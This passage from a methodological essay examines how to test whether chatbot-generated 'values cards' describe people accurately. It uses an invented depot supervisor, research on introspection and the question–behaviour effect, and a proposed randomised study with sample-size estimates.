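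The patients tended to rate everything highly. The median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having a prolonged death, and 8 for living as long as possible. Howard and colleagues had expected patients who valued comfort more to value a long life less, but the correlation between the two ratings was slightly positive (0.08). Wanting to live as long as possible was also unrelated to wanting to avoid machines and tubes. When almost everybody rates comfort at or near the maximum, the rating can't explain why one person chooses comfort care and another chooses a breathing machine.

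The patients may not have been confused, since a person can want both comfort and a long life and can ordinarily have both. The treatment decision forces a trade-off between them that was not in the questionnaire. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients may not recognise such trade-offs, and recommend decision aids that show these trade-offs and connect values to treatments more directly.

Choosing a treatment also depends on what people believe about the facts, not only on their values. *Older patients and intensive care* found that preferences differed between interventions, and argues against reducing a patient's goals to a single yes or no. For example, some patients may think of intensive care as a short trial but of artificial nutrition as long-term dependency. The article also discusses research by Hui and colleagues, in which people often overestimated how well resuscitation works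 and some changed their preference after learning the realistic outcomes. These people could have changed their preference without changing their values.

Bridget's card also leaves out a trade-off. She would probably give 10 out of 10 to both "Help people find and fix their own mistakes" and "Get every parcel out on time". The interview about a struggling team produced a card for the first, and another interview might produce one for the second, but neither card would show which she puts first when a lorry is waiting. Her choice also depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the loader can re-sort the pallet in ten minutes, her card points towards letting him do it, but a supervisor who thinks he needs forty might take over even if she fully shares Bridget's values.

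A values card is more specific than a wish for comfort and comes from a conversation about a particular situation, so it should predict choices somewhat better than these ratings. A chatbot could improve the predictions further by asking what Bridget would sacrifice to give people room, and by including the practical facts in the question. But a single question about compromise may not be enough. Some of the hour-long interviews that failed to predict people's answers to dilemmas included such a question, and it did not improve the predictions.

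### When stating a value changes the choice

All these comparisons assume that people would have made the same choices if nobody had asked about their values. Two lines of research give reason to doubt this.

Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper with Nisbett, later ran experiments with colleagues in which some participants analysed why they felt as they did before stating an attitude, and others simply stated it. The attitudes of those who analysed their reasons matched their later behaviour less closely. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler argued that introspection can also make people's preferences and decisions worse.

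A likely explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Someone asked why they like a friend may mention shared interests, because these are easier to explain than the pleasure of the friend's company. If the two share few interests, the person may report liking the friend less than they actually do. Once they stop thinking about reasons, they treat the friend as they always have.

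This seems to conflict with Morris and colleagues' finding that people report their priorities accurately, but the experiments differed. Morris's participants made their choices and then reported how much each attribute had counted. Wilson's participants looked for reasons before reporting their attitudes, and the search could change those attitudes. MGE's interview contains both kinds of question. The chatbot's question about what Bridget paid attention to in a past decision resembles Morris's task, while its question about what good a rule is meant to protect is closer to asking for reasons.

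Asking people for their reasons before they decide could change their choices and make a correct card look wrong. Suppose "Room to Own It" describes Bridget's usual behaviour correctly, and the tester has her write down her reasons before each decision. "The customer needs the report tomorrow" is easier to defend in writing than a feeling that her colleague is about to spot the mistake, so she may correct more totals herself than she normally would. The card will then seem wrong. Testers should therefore record the decision first and ask about it afterwards.

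The same process could make a wrong card accurate for a while. If Bridget had never thought much about people's pride in their repairs, but named it because it sounded like a good reason, she might start acting on it in the days after the interview. Conversations with chatbots have changed people's reported values, though the change largely faded within the same session. A tester who observes only her first few shifts could mistake a temporary effect for evidence that the card was accurate.

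The second line of research concerns the question–behaviour effect, in which asking people about an action makes them more likely to do it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, give an example in which 26% of students who had been asked whether they intended to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not been asked. Across 116 tests, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. It was larger for actions that are easy or socially desirable, and among students.

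Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found a much smaller effect. They reviewed only randomised trials of health behaviour, and the average effect across 43 studies with about 104,000 people was 0.06. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The effect was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. The reviews cover different behaviours and types of question, but the result from those six trials makes the larger estimate hard to accept as it stands. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta, who all worked on the 2020 review, had already concluded in a 2016 commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues that the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

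Suppose that supervisors who have not had an interview let people fix their own mistakes half the time. An effect of 0.24 would raise this to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 would raise it to about 53%. If every supervisor's card predicted this choice, the cards' accuracy would rise by the same amount, even though they described the supervisors no better than before. The 11-point rise would be about as large as the improvement that two-hour interviews produced in predictions of people's survey answers, while the three-point rise would matter much less.

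The effect could also make a correct card look wrong. Suppose the chatbot had written an unflattering but accurate card saying that Bridget looks for the quickest way to get a mistake off her desk. Reading it might embarrass her into giving people more time, and her later decisions would then contradict the card. Projects rarely produce cards like this, so the question–behaviour effect would make most cards look more accurate.

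An interview may have only a small effect. Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Janiszewski and Chandon in which predicting general purchases did not make people rate specific purchases as more likely. A general card about leaving people room might similarly have little influence on what Bridget does with a particular pallet. Among the trials Miles and colleagues reviewed, the seven that used interviews instead of questionnaires had an average effect of 0.02. But those interviews were about health matters such as contraception, and they didn't end with participants approving an attractive description of themselves. A values card might have more influence, or less. Researchers could find out as these trials did, by observing some randomly chosen supervisors without interviewing them first.

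## Running the three tests on the same people

Suppose one study finds that 60% of people recognise their own card, another that 60% get a matching card from a second interview, and a third that 60% of cards predict their owner's decisions better than a stranger's card does. If each study used different people, the share of cards that pass all three tests could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the cards that people recognise might predict their decisions no better than a stranger's card does. To find the overlap, a tester has to give all three tests to the same people.

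### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that to validate a measure, researchers must show that it agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and differs from measures of other things (discriminant validity). Checking both requires measuring several characteristics of the same people, each by more than one method.

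In one of their examples, researchers measured people's attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, first by interview and then with a check-list of descriptive traits. Much of the pattern in the interviews came from the method. In the interviews with 57 people, attitudes to father and boss had a correlation of 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to boss and peers had an even higher correlation, 0.76, and on the check-list the correlation between father and boss was only 0.23. People's attitudes to their boss in the interview also had almost no correlation with the same attitudes on the check-list (−0.10).

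For Campbell and Fiske, reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. Recognising a card and giving a second interview are fairly similar, because both depend on what Bridget believes about herself. If those two tests agree, they may both be measuring her self-image. Her decisions are a more independent source, so their agreement with the card is stronger evidence of validity. For discriminant validity, her card should predict her decisions better than another supervisor's card does, and it should predict her decisions about mistakes better than those about unrelated matters.

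*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a small study that gave several such tests to the same 20 people. They chatted with a friendly chatbot over several weeks and completed Schwartz's values questionnaire. Each person then read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written one answer from the person's chats (average rating 77), one from their questionnaire scores (73), one for a random persona (51) and one for a persona with opposite values (35).

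The answers based on chats and on questionnaires therefore did about equally well. But when the same people compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their questionnaire to the one a model had inferred from their chats. Running only one of these tests would have led to a different conclusion than running only the other. The researchers say they measured perceived alignment, and they did not test later decisions. They also used random and opposite personas as the alternatives. Participants found the opposite persona easy to spot, so a swapped card would have been a harder comparison.

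### A study of depot supervisors

The following study could test all of this by randomly assigning supervisors like Bridget to three equal groups. The *card group* is interviewed and sees the card, the *withheld group* is interviewed but does not see the card, and the *late group* is not interviewed until after the decisions.

1. **Week 0, questionnaire.** All the supervisors answer ten short questions about how they handle mistakes, such as how often they let an experienced colleague try again.
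2. **Week 0, interview.** The card group and the withheld group talk to a chatbot about the manager whose staff keep making mistakes. The card group can correct the resulting card, and they keep a copy. The tester also saves the uncorrected drafts, so that the two groups' cards are comparable.
3. **Week 4, recognition test.** Both interviewed groups try to find their own card among six, with the precautions about distractors and paraphrasing that any recognition test needs.
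4. **Weeks 5 to 8, decisions.** Whenever the depot's software flags a mistake, the supervisor taps a button to send it back to the person who made it or to correct it herself, and the software carries out her choice. It also records whether a lorry is waiting and how long the person has worked there. The tester collects 25 of these decisions from each supervisor and does not show them to the employer.
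5. **Week 9, second interview.** An interviewer who has not seen the first card or the decisions talks to the two interviewed groups about the same scenario. The late group has its first interview.

During the same four weeks, the supervisors also make about ten decisions that don't involve mistakes on the shift. Some should be decisions where the same value could matter in another setting, such as whether to let the volunteers at a charity event work out their own packing plan. Others should be unrelated to the value, such as how to split £20 with a stranger. If Bridget's card predicts what she does with the volunteers, it applies more widely than the interview showed. If it also predicts how she splits the money, it probably reflects something more general about her, such as generosity.

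The second interviewer should be a person, or at least a model from another company. A new session with the same chatbot would test little more than reliability, because its style of questioning and phrasing would be the same both times.

The withheld group see their card in the recognition test a week before the decisions start. Nobody tells them which card is theirs, but some will recognize it, and this could influence their decisions. The tester could move their recognition test to week 9, but they would then have had longer to forget the interview, so their scores would no longer be comparable with the card group's. The later test is better if avoiding influence on the decisions matters more than having comparable recognition scores.

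The late group shows how supervisors decide when nobody has interviewed them. If the interviewed groups send back 60% of mistakes and the late group sends back 50%, the interview has probably changed what people do. The late group's cards, written in week 9, can also be compared with decisions that no interview had influenced. But a supervisor may draw on those recent decisions when she talks to the chatbot, which weakens the comparison. Su and colleagues had the same problem. They asked their four fixed follow-up questions after the dilemmas so that the questions could not affect the dilemma answers, but the dilemmas could then have affected the follow-up answers.

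### Five predictions for each decision

A language model reads a description of each situation that omits the supervisor's choice, and predicts what she did. It does this four times: with her own card, with a swapped card, with her answers to the questionnaire, and with no information about her. The fifth prediction is the majority answer of a separate panel of supervisors who read the same descriptions.

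The questionnaire is included because a longer source doesn't always predict choices better than a short one. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which digital twins scored 0.765 for accuracy with demographic details alone and 0.757 with up to 500 of the person's own answers. If ten questions predict Bridget's decisions as well as her card does, a project aimed only at prediction doesn't need the interview.

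For the swapped cards, the tester can shuffle the whole set once, so that every card is used once as someone's own and once as a stranger's. An unusually well-written card then helps both sides of the comparison equally. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, did this with demographic records. They gave language models eight of a survey respondent's earlier answers, along with that person's own record, a randomly chosen person's record, or no record. For the typical model, the person's own record slightly improved predictions of individual answers, while a stranger's did not.

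The result was different for estimates of how opinions were distributed across the whole sample. With most of the models, much of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced people's own records with census records or invented personas. A values project that checked only totals could be misled in the same way, because cards might help a model predict that supervisors send back 55% of mistakes even if each supervisor had somebody else's card.

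Wang and colleagues also grouped the models' answers by the record in the prompt instead of by the person, which showed how strongly the models were following the record. The same check is useful when a swapped card predicts as well as the right one. If the model's predictions hardly change with the card, the model may have ignored it, and the result is weak evidence about the card. If the predictions change a lot but are no more accurate with the right card, the problem is more likely to be the card's content.

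Correlations need similar care because their size depends on how they are calculated. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each outcome, and point out that another study of digital twins got much higher correlations by calculating them across questions for each person. Nearly every supervisor lets an apprentice fix the rota, and hardly any holds up a lorry. A model given only this information will make predictions that correlate well with Bridget's choices across situations, but it will make the same predictions for her colleagues.

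The tester has to fix the predictions before anyone sees the decisions, because people and models both find evidence more easily when they have the answer. The tester does this by publishing a dated copy of the cards, the list of swaps, the model's instructions and the scoring rule before week 5. Su and colleagues had to discard one participant's results from their blind audit because the auditing model had accidentally seen that participant's answers.

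### What different patterns of results would suggest

| Recognised? | Second card matches? | Own card's predictions | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Better than a swapped card's | Something personal that guides choices |
| Yes | Yes | No better than with no card | A self-image with little effect on choices |
| No | Yes or no | Better than a swapped card's | A guide the person does not see, or a poorly worded card |
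| Yes or no | Yes or no | Better than with no card, but only as good as a swapped card's | A common value, with no personal information |
| Yes | No | Better than a swapped card's | One of several values, or a value that has since changed |
| No | No | No better than with no card | Probably a failed interview |

Each interpretation has alternatives. People may fail to recognise an accurate card because the distractors were too similar. A card may fail to predict because the job left little freedom to choose, in which case the majority answer will nearly always be right. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities for when two methods disagree: neither method measures the characteristic, only one of them does, or there is no single characteristic to measure. The third is easy to overlook. For example, what Bridget describes as leaving people room may not be what makes her send a mistake back.

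The table is more reliable for groups than for individuals. Su and colleagues report that the full transcript predicted 63% of one participant's answers, the highest score in their first group of 20 people, which averaged 40%. Even if all 20 were equally predictable, with 25 questions each the highest score would typically be about 58% by chance.

Bridget's invented record of 80 mistakes is long enough to try the table on one person. Suppose she picked out "Room to Own It" both times she was tested. Her second interview produced "A Fair Try", which shares half its lines with the first card. The swapped card is "Learning from Mistakes". For simplicity, the predictor reads both cards literally, as advice to send every mistake back. Most supervisors send a mistake back only if a newcomer made it and no lorry is waiting.

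| Basis for the prediction | Right with no lorry waiting | Right with a lorry about to leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Room to Own It" | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 30 of 80 |
| "Learning from Mistakes" (swapped) | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 30 of 80 |
| Majority answer | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 68 of 80 |
| "Room to Own It", but only when there is time | 28 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 66 of 80 |

The card is right about only 30 of Bridget's 80 decisions, more likely because its scope is wrong than because it describes a self-image she recognises and repeats but rarely acts on. It is right most of the time when no lorry is waiting and almost never when one is. With a condition about time, it would be right 66 times. The tester thought of that condition after seeing the decisions, though, and would have to check it on new ones.

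Even the corrected card does slightly worse than the majority answer, and "Learning from Mistakes" would also score 66 with the same condition, so the card most plausibly describes a common value. Bridget differs from most supervisors in one respect, since she sent mistakes back to experienced colleagues in nine of the 20 cases where there was time. An assistant could learn something from a card that explained which nine that it could not learn from her colleagues, but neither of her cards explains this.

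### Estimating the sample

The number of people needed depends on how much the gain from a card varies between them. The best available guide is Su and colleagues' comparison of predictions from the full transcript with predictions from no information. The 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, so it extended 3.25 points on either side of its centre. Dividing by 1.96 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of participants gives the standard deviation of the gain across people:

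3.25 ÷ 1.96 × √46 = 11.2 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the study needs

((1.96 + 0.84) × 11.2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 110 people.

The 0.84 comes from the 80% and the 1.96 from the 5%. A gain of two points would take about 250 people, and a gain of one point nearly 1,000. A gain of ten points, like the one that two-hour interviews produced on survey questions, would take about a dozen.

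This estimate assumes that each person makes 25 decisions, that nobody drops out, and that the gain of a person's own card over a swapped card varies as much as the gain in Su and colleagues' comparison. The last assumption is the weakest. Their other comparisons had wider or narrower intervals, and using those gives estimates from 50 to 130 people. If the variation comes entirely from having so few decisions per person, a study with ten decisions each would need about 275 people.

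Deng and colleagues provide a second check. Their interviews improved predictions of people's ratings by 1.6 points with fixed questions and 1.2 points with adaptive ones, compared with using demographic details alone, so three points is a fairly optimistic target. Given how much these gains varied between participants, a new study would need about 190 people to detect the larger gain reliably and about 360 to detect the smaller.

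With 110 supervisors in each of the three groups, the study needs 330 people who stay to the end, or about 410 recruits if one in five leaves. It is harder to test whether recognised cards predict better than unrecognised ones, because that compares different people. If 40% of the 220 people in the interviewed groups pick the right card, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 4.3 points between their gain and the others' gain. Lucky guesses among the correct picks would make any real difference look smaller.

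The late group's comparison also has limits. If supervisors' rates of sending mistakes back have a standard deviation of 18 points, the study could reliably detect a change caused by the interview if it were at least about six points. It could therefore detect the 11-point rise implied by the older review of the question–behaviour effect, but not reliably detect the three-point rise implied by the newer one. A pilot with 30 or 40 supervisors would replace most of these assumptions with measurements before anyone paid for the full study.

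### Failures on the descriptive and self-shaping readings

How much a failed prediction matters depends on whether the card is supposed to describe what already guided Bridget or to express a standard that the interview helped her form. The late group's decisions are the cleanest evidence on the descriptive reading, because those supervisors had not yet been interviewed when they decided. If their cards predict those decisions no better than swapped cards do, that counts heavily against the claim that the interview uncovers what was guiding people. It counts very little against the self-shaping reading, because the interview that helped form the standard came after the decisions.

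Failure to recognise the card has almost the opposite implications. A description can be accurate even if the person it describes doesn't see herself in it. But Bridget can hardly hold herself to a standard that she can't tell from five others after a month. If she fails a fair recognition test twice, that counts strongly against the self-shaping reading of her card, even if the card predicts what she does.

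Comparing the card group with the withheld group tests the self-shaping reading more directly. If reading and keeping a card helps people form a commitment, the card group's second interviews should match their first cards more closely than the withheld group's do. Their decisions should also fit their cards better, perhaps more so as the four weeks go on. If only the card group's decisions fit, the cards changed people more than they described them. If neither difference appears, there is little reason to think the cards shaped anybody, and it is hard to defend a card that failed to predict its owner's decisions by saying the owner is still growing into the standard it describes.

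Some decisions that go against the card may be lapses. After week 8, the interviewer could check by showing each supervisor three of her own decisions, without mentioning the card, and asking whether she would do the same again. If Bridget says that re-sorting the pallet was obviously right with a lorry waiting, the card is too broad on both readings.
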